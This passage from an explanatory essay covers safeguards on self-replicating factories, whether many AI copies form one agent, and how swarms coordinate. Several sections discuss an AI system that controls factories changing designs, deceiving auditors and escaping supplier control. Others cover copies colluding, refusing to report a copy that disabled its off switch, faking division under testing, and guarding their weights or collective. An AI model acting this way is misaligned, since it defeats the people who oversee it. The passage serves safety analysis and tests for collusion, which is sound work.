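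Such mistakes can do more harm when a person commands a whole group, because one order affects many machines. In Kolling and colleagues' experiment, each instruction affected about 30 robots when people used beacons and about 10 when they selected groups. Among people using beacons, those whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower. Robots changed behaviour more than twice as often with beacons, and the researchers concluded that many of these changes made the results worse. Some robots changed behaviour only because they had wandered into range of a beacon that the operator had placed for others.

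The program that ran without an operator made the robots wander randomly, which suited open ground but worked less well on maps with obstacles. The robots kept wandering there even though the designers' instructions no longer fitted the situation. This is one of the main reasons to keep a person involved, since an operator may know something the robots can't sense or may realise that the purpose of the mission has changed.

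Faster links and better steering don't correct a mistaken goal, and they can spread its effects sooner. An operator could limit the damage by trying a new order on a small part of the swarm first, but this works only if problems appear quickly and at a small scale. For example, a trial wouldn't reveal that the whole swarm would drain a reservoir, because a few machines would take too little water for anyone to notice.

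## Copying errors and ways to stop replication

If an ordinary factory makes a robot with a bad arm, the result is one bad robot, but a self-replicating robot with a bad arm may build more robots with bad arms. People who direct a replicating population therefore have to deal with faults that machines pass on to their copies, as well as faults in the original machines.

### How a fault spreads

Suppose a population starts with one sound machine, and every machine makes one copy per round. One copy in a hundred comes out with a fault that doesn't affect how fast it copies, and faulty machines make only faulty copies. In each round, 100 sound machines make 99 sound copies and one faulty one. They become 199 while the whole population doubles, so the sound share shrinks slightly every time:

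share without a fault after n rounds = (1 − 0.01/2)^n

After twenty rounds, about 90.5% of the 1,048,576 machines have no fault. The other 9.5%, or about 100,000 machines, carry one. About 9,600 of these got it from a new copying error, and the rest inherited it.

The 9.5% is an average, and the actual share of faulty machines depends heavily on when the mistakes happen. The very first copy has a 1% chance of being faulty, and if it is, at least half of the final population carries a fault. A mistake in the last round affects only one machine, so inspectors would prevent the most faults by checking the earliest copies.

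Most faults slow a machine down or break it. Chirikjian expects manufacturing errors to compound and almost always make later generations work less well. This may not matter much for a space factory, since one that multiplied itself 10 to 100 times before failing would still be very useful. But the typical fault is a poor guide to how the population will change, because a fault that speeds up copying spreads, while one that prevents copying disappears with the machine that has it.

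A replicator built for manufacturing could copy itself faster if it stopped doing useful work. In von Neumann's design, the instructions can describe an extra device, D, that does this work. Suppose that building D takes a fifth of the copying time. A machine whose instructions have lost D then doubles 1.25 times in each round, the time the other machines take to double once. The table starts with one faster machine in 1,024 and shows its descendants' share of the population.

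| Doublings per ordinary round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 3% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Forty rounds of doubling would turn 1,024 machines into more than a quadrillion, but an industry of large robots would run out of energy or materials long before that. A modest advantage in copying speed therefore has little time to matter while the population is growing. It can still matter afterwards, when new machines only replace worn-out ones, if the faster type keeps getting a larger share of the supplies.

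The speed of copying also affects how long people would have to notice that some machines had stopped doing their job. They would have 40 years at one round a year, but only about 11 hours at the 1,000 seconds per copy in Drexler's 1986 sketch.

### When replicators evolve

Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for evolution. The machines must multiply, their offspring must resemble them, and the copying must sometimes be inexact. If the inherited differences also affect how well machines survive or copy themselves, natural selection follows. Without copying errors, one design can still crowd out another, but no new designs appear.

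Some researchers want their replicators to evolve. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, distinguish machines that only copy themselves from "evo-replicators", which also evolve, and "maker-replicators", which also manufacture goods. Von Neumann wanted both abilities. He was trying to explain how simple ancestors could have complex descendants, so unlike a factory owner, he needed a machine that could survive some changes to its instructions.

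Software provides the clearest demonstration of what evolution does to replicators. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray made the copying slightly unreliable. As *More Recent Developments* recounts, the programs became faster at copying themselves, and parasites appeared. These had less to copy, like a machine without device D, but were too short to reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code instead.

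Tierra is weaker evidence that machines would keep getting more capable. Artificial evolution has tended to produce little novelty after an initial burst, and no system had matched the continuing novelty of biological evolution when *More Recent Developments* appeared. Tierra's programs also had no materials to find or parts to build.

Even simple replicators could do harm if they evolved outdoors. Taylor and Dorin warn in *The Next Evolution* that such replicators could take matter, energy and living space from existing species, much as invasive species do, even though they would share no biochemistry with those species. Taylor and Dorin don't estimate how likely this is.

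Freitas and Merkle reply that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years. Farmers breed animals, brewers use yeast, and engineered bacteria have made human insulin since 1982. These examples show that people can use replicators profitably, but some living replicators escape control, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics. Freitas and Merkle accept that artificial replicators should not evolve. They call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation, cannot evolve, does not compete with living things for resources, and does not feed on them.

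### Checking the copies

The simplest safeguard is a checksum, a short number that a machine calculates from its instructions. A new machine calculates the number again from its own copy and compares the two. If they differ, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

A random error has about one chance in 4.3 billion of leaving a 32-bit checksum unchanged. If all the faults in the earlier example were errors in the instructions, about 10,000 of the million or so copies would be faulty. The chance that even one of them would pass the check is about two in a million. Error-correcting codes also repair the error. For instance, a machine could store its instructions three times and follow the majority wherever the versions disagree.

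Both methods depend on the checking equipment working. If a fault makes the checker approve everything, the machine's descendants may inherit the broken checker and then accumulate other errors. A checksum also does not protect against someone who deliberately changes the instructions and calculates a new checksum to match.

Copying errors can also come from faults in the hardware. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author on desktop factories, that a badly built robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect, even from perfect instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change to DNA.

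Chirikjian suggests using symmetry to catch some of these physical errors. If a factory casts a part in a mould and then uses the casting to make the next mould, small flaws build up. But if the part is meant to be the same on all sides, random dents will differ from side to side, and the factory can use the mismatch to correct them. This assumes that the errors are uneven. If every casting shrinks by 1% in all directions, the part stays symmetrical but is 18% too small after twenty generations. A gauge from outside would reveal the shrinkage, as long as the factory didn't replace it with one made from its own shrunken parts.

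### Designs that break when they change

Designers can also try to ensure that altered machines don't work at all. Drexler, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thinks mechanical designs naturally have this property because their parts have to fit together exactly. Living things usually survive small changes because they descended from ancestors that survived them. Drexler concludes that building a replicator that could evolve would be a separate and difficult task.

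The form of the instructions also affects whether a copying error can produce a working machine. A recipe lists steps, so changing "build four arms" to "build five arms" could produce a working machine with an extra arm. A blueprint specifies each part and its position, so adding an arm would require many matching changes at once. Freitas and Merkle therefore prefer blueprints. Merkle also suggested in 1989 that replicators should not exchange instructions as living things do through sex, since exchange combines useful changes that arose separately. A robot industry would find that rule hard to follow, because one of the main attractions of software is that an improvement found by one machine can be copied to all the others.

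Brittle designs prevent small accidental changes from producing a new working type, provided that no likely error leads to another viable design. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited a replicator for this. Brittleness also conflicts with the need for machines that work outdoors to tolerate damage and adapt to surprises. The 1980 lunar study group thought that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. The argument for brittleness is therefore stronger for a desktop factory fed with pure chemicals than for robots that run a mine.

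### Keeping something essential outside

Merkle's main proposal is to keep the instructions out of the replicators. In what he calls the broadcast architecture, one central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor carries out instructions as they arrive and stores none. The constructors can build more constructors while the signal lasts, and they stop when it ends. Freitas and Merkle point out that a living cell works somewhat like this, with the nucleus sending messages to as many as ten million ribosomes.

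If constructors receive their instructions by broadcast instead of storing them, one that escapes has no plans and can't reproduce. Errors in the instructions don't accumulate from one generation to the next, because every generation receives its instructions from the same original. Hardware defects can still accumulate, and a mistake in the original reaches every constructor at once.

Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* applies the same idea to space, with people on Earth broadcasting the plans to machines throughout the solar system. A forum post, *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, proposes a hierarchy in which each tiny robot downloads its instructions from a robot one level up and never copies them itself. The post's author later added that checksums and error correction would probably be enough. They may be enough for accidental errors, but they don't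 give anyone a way to switch the machines off.

The off switch works only if people control the transmitter. Freitas and Merkle say the design is most clearly safe when the central computer is large and under direct human control. If an AI system runs the central computer, people can stop the constructors only by stopping the AI system or cutting its signal.

Designers can also make a replicator depend on a vitamin part, an artificial fuel or component that doesn't exist in nature. The replicator then can't multiply in the wild, which rules out the accidental form of grey goo. This assumes that no change to the design can remove the need for the vitamin, so it works best alongside safeguards against copying errors. It also assumes that the supplier is willing and able to refuse to provide the part.

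### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler, Merkle and others began drafting rules for molecular manufacturing at a workshop in California in February 1999. The Foresight Institute published a version in 2000. Under its rules, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It also discourages evolution in manufacturing systems and recommends both broadcast instructions and vitamins. The table lists the version's other technical safeguards.

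| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the stored design so that any copying error scrambles it | A slightly altered machine that still works | The decoding equipment is sound and the key is secure |
| Keep an audit trail of replication | Copies that nobody knows about | The records are complete and someone outside checks them |
| Route control signals through the whole device | A detached part that works alone | Nobody gives the part new controls |
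| Program an end date | Machines that continue after their job is finished | The date and clock survive copying |

An end date stops replication only if the whole population shares it. If each machine instead wears out after making two copies, the population still grows by about 62% a round. End dates also need protection from copying errors, because a machine that has lost its date keeps replicating after the others stop, and the whole surviving population then descends from such machines.

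The guidelines were voluntary and modeled on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA research, which many privately funded laboratories followed even though they were not required to. The drafters hoped that cheaper insurance would encourage companies to comply. Freitas and Merkle went further and wanted national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe.

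Lawmakers did much less. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The final law limited the study to whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017 and which have no legal force, call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves rapidly.

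*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) argues that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. It also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. It suggests monitoring for rogue replicators and building an "immune system" of defensive machines to disable them, but admits that an attacker might turn those machines against the people they protect.

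### When the system in charge wants growth

Jacobstein has in mind a terrorist group or other non-state adversary. In the catastrophic scenario, the adversary is the AI system that directs the factories. That system would send the broadcasts, hold the encryption keys and order the vitamin parts. It could also send every machine a later end date.

An AI system could change its machines deliberately, without any copying errors. Taylor and Dorin point out that a machine could copy what it has learned directly into its offspring, or deliberately design a better one. A new design would come with a new checksum, so copies of it would pass the check. Safeguards against evolution would then help the AI system by keeping its machines faithful to the design it chose.

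Only safeguards that people control from outside the factory could still work. A separate organisation could hold the keys, keep the audit trail or make the vitamin part, which the factory needs but cannot make itself. The key-holder would need a way to judge which designs to approve, and an AI system might deceive the auditors. Withholding a part is simpler because the organisation only has to control whether the factory gets it.

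Cutting off a factory's supply of vitamin parts limits its growth less as closure rises. Suppose a 10,000-tonne factory has 100 tonnes of these parts in store when its suppliers cut it off. At 90% closure, it can add 1,000 tonnes before the parts run out. At 99%, it can add 10,000 tonnes and double in size. At 99.9%, it can grow to eleven times its original size, and at full closure the suppliers have no power over it. Higher closure also frees a growing industry from shortages, so its owners have good commercial reasons to pursue it even if they don't want to escape control.

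Governments could require every self-replicating factory to depend on one part that only outside plants make. This would cost little until the suppliers could no longer keep up with demand. The owners would then have the most to gain from making the part themselves.

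## Whether many copies of one system are one agent

An AI system in charge of an industry would probably run as thousands of copies, doing different jobs in different data centres. If the copies act as one agent, the people who hold the keys and make the parts the factories can't make themselves face a single opponent that can try to influence all of them at once. People can use some copies to check others if the copies act as separate agents, and a copy trying to escape control then needs the others to cooperate.

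### Four meanings of "one mind"

Calling many copies "one mind" can mean that they have the same goals. Two search parties looking for the same lost child share a goal even when they are out of radio contact. It can also mean that the copies share information, so that what one learns soon reaches the others. Shared information doesn't imply shared goals, since traders on an exchange all see the same prices but try to profit at one another's expense.

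A third meaning is that the copies have one decision procedure. This can mean that every copy runs the same procedure, or that a single procedure takes in information from all the copies and issues orders to all of them. Copies of one system fit the first description from the start, but they fit the second only if something connects them.

Finally, "one mind" can mean one subject of experience, which feels things as a whole, as a person does. A group that feels nothing could still seize a power grid, because its goals, information and decisions determine what it can do. Whether the group has experiences matters for its moral status, meaning whether its own interests count.

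The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness arises from the organisation of matter, the United States is probably conscious. Its people exchange vast amounts of information, and the country monitors and responds to its surroundings, much as an animal does. It is hard to name, without seeming arbitrary, something that every conscious brain has and the country lacks, although many people find the conclusion absurd. A connected network of AI copies would raise the same puzzle. List (2021), who compares AI systems with companies as non-human agents, suggests that conscious AI systems might deserve a stronger moral status than companies have, but considers this very hypothetical for now.

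### Forests, grafts and colonies

Biologists have a similar counting problem. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. A forester counts many trees, because felling one trunk leaves the others standing, while a geneticist counts one organism. A cutting planted elsewhere would have Pando's genes but not its roots. A grafted apple tree is the opposite case, because a branch of one variety is joined to the trunk of another and two sets of genes share one supply of sap.

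In most animals, common genes, physical connection and joint action occur together, so nobody has to choose which of them defines an individual. In plants and AI systems, they can occur separately. If someone steals a system's weights and runs a copy offline, that copy resembles a plant cutting, which has the same genes as its parent but grows separately. If models from three companies share one memory and one task, they resemble a graft, in which genetically different plants grow as one. Each model may work more closely with the other two than with distant copies of itself.

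Common inheritance alone doesn't hold a group together. The cells of a human body have almost the same genes, yet some turn cancerous and multiply at the body's expense, and the immune system destroys many of these. Worker honeybees sometimes lay eggs, which other workers eat. Bodies and hives usually act as one partly because their members have a common interest and partly because they suppress members that act against it.

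### What an AI system might count as itself

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists six boundaries that an AI system could draw around itself. Self-preservation means something different for each one. The last column of the table follows the paper's reasoning, though the entries for the instance and the scaffolded system are extrapolations.

| Boundary | What it includes | What the system might try to protect |
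|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training | The weights, against deletion or change |
| Persona | A character that could also run on other weights | Prompts and transcripts that would train a successor to behave the same way |
| Instance | One conversation and its record | That record |
| Scaffolded system | A model with its tools, prompts and memory | Its memory and its access to tools |
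| Lineage | Successive versions of a model | The line as a whole, while accepting that new versions replace old ones |
| Collective | All running instances of the same weights | The whole, even at the cost of single instances |

How far people could trust one copy to guard another depends partly on what the copy regards as itself. A copy that identifies only with its own conversation loses nothing by reporting a second copy, but one that identifies with the collective would be reporting itself.

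According to the paper, AI systems rarely have a clear sense of where to draw the boundary around themselves, and many follow cues from the user and the setting. Telling a model where its boundary lies can change its behaviour as much as changing its goal. The number of agents in a group of copies may therefore depend on training and instructions, which developers can influence. The paper predicts that this influence will shrink as AI systems learn more from text written by other AI systems and their self-descriptions become more stable.

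An AI system's own account of its identity is weak evidence, because the account may change with the wording of the question and need not match what the system does when something is at stake.

### Copies chosen for loyalty

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of a brain emulation could become extremely united. Emulations, which nobody has made yet, would be programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

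An emulation's makers would start by testing its loyalties. They could put copies through staged situations, inspect the software directly and save a version they trusted. Every copy of that version would start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh one.

Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its loyalties on any given day. If nobody replaced them, about 3,060 would have changed after a year. If they were all replaced every morning from a saved version, only about ten would have changed by evening. But any flaw in the saved version would be present in all 10,000, every day.

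An emulation might accept deletion because of its views on survival. Some people think psychological similarity is what matters in survival, and they might regard being replaced by last night's version of themselves as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death. AI systems may not need persuading. Developers can already start thousands of conversations from the same weights and end each one at any time.

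Shulman also expects competition to favour superorganisms. Cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of the computers the workers run on. A superorganism could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, use fresh copies of it for short jobs and delete each one afterwards, which might multiply the superorganism's output several times. Emulations that refused deletion could then no longer afford the computers they need to run.

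Such a group would be hard to deter. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack destroys an enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. Self-interested attackers would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had new computers. The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two states that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect weapons sites, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version so they brought no secrets home. But a government could also staff its police with loyal copies and make a tyranny permanent.

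The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take resources to maintain and may improve coordination less than Shulman supposes. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a species, and within a team than within a nation. Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. Copies that do different jobs also have to adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A superorganism that kept returning to one saved version might have workers who were adequate at every job but worse than specialists. If it let its copies specialise, it would have to spend resources finding and correcting changes in their values.

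Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little better than strangers. He expects this to make organisations somewhat larger, but sees no reason for them to grow until one includes a whole civilisation.

The drawback that Hanson describes is small for short, repetitive jobs, where a copy has little to learn and not much time to change. It is much larger for a copy that has run the same refinery for two years and learned the refinery's faults. A robot industry would need both kinds of worker. The most uniform copies would probably do routine work, and the copies with the most responsibility would have the most distinctive experience.

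### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Copies might act together without exchanging messages, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Decision theorists disagree about whether that expectation should affect a copy's choice.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a version of the prisoners' dilemma with money. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1 million if the other player leaves theirs. The table applies this to two copies of one AI system.

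| | B leaves the $1,000 | B takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the $1,000 | Each gets $1,000,000 | A gets nothing, B gets $1,001,000 |
| A takes the $1,000 | A gets $1,001,000, B gets nothing | Each gets $1,000 |

Suppose two copies, A and B, each want money for themselves. Each ends up $1,000 richer by taking the money, whatever the other does. But if both take it, they get $1,000 each, when they could have had a million each by leaving it.

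But A could also reason that B is a copy, so if A leaves the money, B has probably left it too. If p is the probability that they choose alike, A's expected winnings are:

leaving the money = p × $1,000,000

taking the money = $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Leaving the money gives the higher expected payoff whenever p is above 0.5005. At p = 0.9, it gives $900,000, against $101,000 for taking the money. By this calculation, copies that predict each other only slightly better than a coin toss should cooperate.

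Lewis derives the same threshold but would take the $1,000 even if he were certain that the other player would choose as he did. His choice doesn't affect the other player's, so taking the money leaves him $1,000 richer whether or not he gets the million. He accepts that people who leave the $1,000 will probably get a million, but he doesn't consider this a reason to leave it himself.

David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* argues that a prisoner's dilemma between you and a copy of you is the same problem as Newcomb's. In Newcomb's problem, you can take or leave $1,000, and you also get $1 million if someone has predicted that you will leave it. Lewis argues that the two are the same because watching a copy of you choose is one way of predicting your choice. His *Why Ain'cha Rich?* traces the dispute over whether to take the $1,000 to two conceptions of rationality. On one,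 the rational choice is the one associated with the best expected results, even if it doesn't cause them, while on the other, which Lewis holds, only the results that the choice can change should count.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation and called his reasoning "superrationality". If equally rational players will all reach the same answer, each should choose the answer that works best when everyone chooses it. Leslie (1991) makes a similar argument about an exact double in another part of the universe. Because the double is certain to do whatever Leslie does, Leslie can ensure that a bird dies there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done.

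That argument is most persuasive when the copies have identical inputs. Working copies rarely do, so each would have to estimate how likely the other was to make the same choice.

Even copies that are certain to act alike may not cooperate. Schmidt-Petri argues that the symmetry of the dilemma already implies that two players who maximise their winnings will behave alike. If both reason as Lewis does, they both take the money instead of cooperating. Selfish copies cooperate here only if their training has taught them to reason in the way Lewis rejects.

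The dilemma disappears if the copies want the same outcome. If both are raising money for a single project, the project gets $2,000,000 when both leave the money, $1,001,000 when one takes it and $2,000 when both do. Leaving the money is then better whatever the other copy does, so a copy following Lewis's reasoning would also leave it. In this game, shared goals therefore do more to unify the copies than any particular theory of rational choice.

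Copies with shared goals can still fail to coordinate because they think alike. If 1,000 copies have to divide 1,000 mines without communicating, they may all choose the same mine. If each picks at random, about 368 mines will get no copy. Giving each copy a serial number would solve this, but the copies would then have different jobs and begin to have different histories.

### How copies come apart

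Ziesche and Yampolskiy, in *The problem of AI identity*, propose that a later AI is the same as an earlier one if a chain of causes leads from the earlier one's state to the later one's. In this sense, each copy is continuous with the original but not with the other copies, because no copy causes another's states, and different inputs soon make them diverge.

Treating two separate copies as each identical to the original AI creates a logical problem, since two things identical to a third should be identical to each other. One answer, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy borrow from the philosophy of personal identity, is that there were several AIs all along, overlapping like railway lines that share a track before a junction. It seems simpler to say that the copies have a common ancestor. In either case, continuity is poor evidence of cooperation, because by Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition an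 AI that suddenly turns against its makers is still the same AI.

Copies can also conflict when their goals are the same word for word. Two copies that each think "I want to run the refinery" want different things, because "I" refers to whichever copy is thinking it. Philosophers call such goals indexical. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI system that learned to be helpful might want users to get help from any source, or it might want to be the one that helps. If it had the indexical goal, it would gain nothing by sending its weights to an outside computer, because the copy there would be a different agent.

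Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, want courts to be able to deter AI systems directly. They illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either one does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own property, leaving Betty free to continue. To deter this pair, a court has to punish both twins as if they were one agent.

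The twins have two bodies in both stories, and the stories differ only in the twins' goals. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should draw boundaries between AI agents according to their goals. They call this "thick" identity, as opposed to "thin" identity, which only links each action to a responsible human. Thin identity is enough for fining an owner, but predicting whether a thousand copies will resist shutdown together requires thick identity.

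It will often be hard to establish whether many copies of one system are one agent. An AI agent might start seventeen copies of itself, use models from other companies and delete most of them within the hour. The instances' behaviour can also mislead, because two instances may act alike for different reasons or pursue the same goal in different ways.

### Delay and limited attention

Even copies with the same goals can't all know the same things at the same moment. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway around the Earth. A model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second writes 10 in that time, and 20 before it can receive a reply.

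Signals between copies on Earth are delayed by about the time a copy takes to write ten tokens, or half a sentence, so delay is a minor obstacle to a common plan. Delay matters more for fast physical work. A robot arm moving at a metre a second travels ten centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so a controller on the other side of the world could not react in time to catch a slipping part. A nearby copy would have to decide what to do.

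Signals between the parts of a replicating industry would take much longer in space, so each part would compute for longer without input from the others. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and in that time a model running at 100 tokens per second would write 130 tokens. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are, and the same model would write 18,000 to 132,000 tokens in that time.

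On Earth, the tighter limit is how much each copy can read. If 10,000 copies each write 100 tokens a second, together they produce a million tokens a second. A copy that can read 10,000 tokens a second could follow only 100 of the others, even if it did nothing else. It would have to learn about the rest from summaries. A large group could share its main plans, but most of the detail would stay with the copies that dealt with it.

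### When a group is an agent

Members of a company also know different things, yet many companies act consistently. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a group can be an agent in its own right, but that it must do more than add up its members' opinions. To see why, suppose three copies vote on whether a factory can run a new furnace, which needs enough electricity (P) and enough ore (Q).

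| | P: enough electricity? | Q: enough ore? | P and Q: enough of both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's judgments are consistent, but most copies accept P, most accept Q and most reject "P and Q". If the group acted on all three results, some copies would sign contracts for electricity and ore while others cancelled the furnace.

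Pettit describes a legal version in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. A prisoner should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two judges reject each ground, but two also favour a retrial. The outcome depends on whether the court votes on each ground separately or on the retrial itself.

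A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always give consistent answers to every question if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, weights all members equally and treats all questions the same way. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* points out that the inconsistency can arise even when all the members reason logically and independently.

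To act as one agent, a group has to give up one of those conditions. It could vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest, but then it would build the furnace even though two of the three copies think something is missing. It could let one copy decide for everyone. Or it could keep a record of its decisions and overrule any later vote that contradicts them. With the first and third methods, the group can hold a view that most of its members reject, which is why List and Pettit say it has a mind of its own.

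Critics reply that treating the group as a single mind can hide what its members are doing. If the group votes only on P and Q, copy B can block the furnace by voting against P, even though it believes there is enough electricity. An observer who saw only the result would think the group doubted its power supply.

Copies have one advantage over a human committee. If A, B and C pooled their evidence, they would probably all reach the same conclusion, because they would apply the same weights to the same record. The voting problem arises for them mainly when they have incompatible goals or can't share what they know.

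Control of money and computers might also turn a loose group into an agent. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by people and run by AI systems, with its own property and the ability to sue and be sued. Almost any goal requires energy, money and computing power, so the AI systems in charge would have reason to give authority only to systems that shared their goals. Companies that gave authority to systems with conflicting goals would waste resources and fail. The survivors would tend to have coherent goals, and fines would then influence what they did.

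This prediction about incentives also applies outside the law. An AI system that secretly controlled factories would have the same reasons to remove disloyal copies. A group that began with mixed goals could therefore become more unified as it gained resources, which is when people would most want it divided.

### Telling one agent from many

A tester first has to rule out the possibility that the copies act alike only because they have similar inputs. A thousand thermostats all switch on the heating on a cold night without cooperating. Changing something for one copy and watching how the others respond is more informative than observing that they all act alike.

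To test whether ten copies of a system share a goal, a tester could stop one of them. Suppose each copy makes 100 gears a day. If the other nine detect the stoppage and make 80 extra gears between them, even though this sets back their own work, they have replaced 80% of the lost output, which suggests a shared goal. If they detect it and carry on as before, each may be pursuing only its own quota. A general instruction to cover for stopped copies would also lead to extra gears, so the tester should include situations that no instruction covers.

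Another test would offer a copy a choice between a small gain for its own task and a larger gain for another copy's task, then repeat the choice with an unrelated AI system in place of the other copy. If the copy helps only the other copy, it is treating shared weights as a reason to help, but if it helps both equally, it may just be generous. Penalties can reveal the same thing. If penalising one copy changes the behaviour of copies that lost nothing, the group resembles the second pair of twins.

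The tester could trace shared information by giving one copy a harmless invented fact and seeing which others act on it, and how soon. Cutting the link between copies would then help show why they cooperate. If they stop cooperating, they were relying on messages, but if they continue to cooperate on new problems, similar reasoning or an earlier plan may be enough.

The furnace vote suggests two tests for group agency. A tester could give different copies different evidence and check whether the group's orders still made sense together. The tester could also replace half the copies and see whether the group kept its earlier commitments. A human-run company can usually pass both tests. Neither would reveal whether the group felt anything.

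Whether copies act as one agent may depend on the subject. They might compete for computing time and disagree about how to run a refinery, yet all refuse to report a copy that had disabled its off switch. They would be many agents for most purposes, but would act as a united group when people needed them to check one another. Copies that recognised a test could also pretend to be divided, so evidence that they cooperate is more reliable than evidence that they don't.

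## How copies and swarms have coordinated in practice

In spring, a honeybee colony often splits. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, which cluster, usually on a tree branch, until they choose a new home. The biologist Thomas Seeley and others have studied this choice closely, because the swarm reaches a good decision that no single bee makes. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, most of the bees never visit a possible nest site, and most of those that do visit only one. Swarms still consistently agree on the best site.

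### Dances, stop signals and a quorum

A honeybee scout that finds a promising hollow tree flies back and performs a waggle dance on the swarm's cluster, which shows other scouts where the site is. Scouts dance more intensely for better sites. Other scouts inspect the tree and may start dancing for it too, and the swarm reaches agreement over hours or days. *The neglected bee trees* explains that every scout stops dancing after a while, however good its site is, so a site keeps its support only if new scouts keep approving it.

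Scouts also interrupt one another. In the account given by *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another, and a bee that receives several of these becomes uncommitted again. The swarm has decided when the bees committed to one site reach a quorum. With two sites, the model for site A is:

dA/dt = γU − αA + ρUA − βAB

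A and B are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and U is the uncommitted share. The four terms stand for scouts that find site A by themselves, supporters that lose interest, scouts recruited by dances, and supporters lost to stop signals.

Recruitment magnifies small differences in quality. Suppose each supporter of A brings in a net 0.5 supporters an hour, and each supporter of B brings in 0.2. While most scouts are still uncommitted, A's support grows about twelvefold in five hours, and B's less than threefold.

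Stop signals widen the gap in support between two sites. If 30% of scouts support A and 10% support B, and both groups' signals are equally effective, the sites lose the same number of supporters, but that loss is three times as large a share of B's support. A small chance lead can therefore grow until one site reaches the quorum, even if the two sites are equally good.

*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* reports that individual bees and ants do not seem to compare sites. They would not need to if each scout accepted any site that met its own standard. If those standards vary, a better site satisfies more scouts. Some ants reach the same result without dancing. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes ant scouts that lead nestmates to a site one at a time and wait longer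 before doing so if the site is poor. Once enough ants are leading others to one site, they start carrying nestmates there, which is faster than leading them.

The bees share signals and an interest in finding a good nest. The swarm behaves as one agent when deciding where to live, because it chooses between options and then moves to its choice together. This is a narrow kind of unity. The sites barely change while the scouts are deciding, and every bee can act on the same answer. People can also follow the process, because the scouts dance on the surface of the cluster, where observers can read which sites they favour.

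### Copies that play games without messages

Each copy of an AI system can expect the others to reason as it does, an advantage that bees lack. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use this advantage when they can't communicate. They had 13 models play single-round games, about 53,000 times in all. Each copy was told only the rules and that the other players were running the same model.

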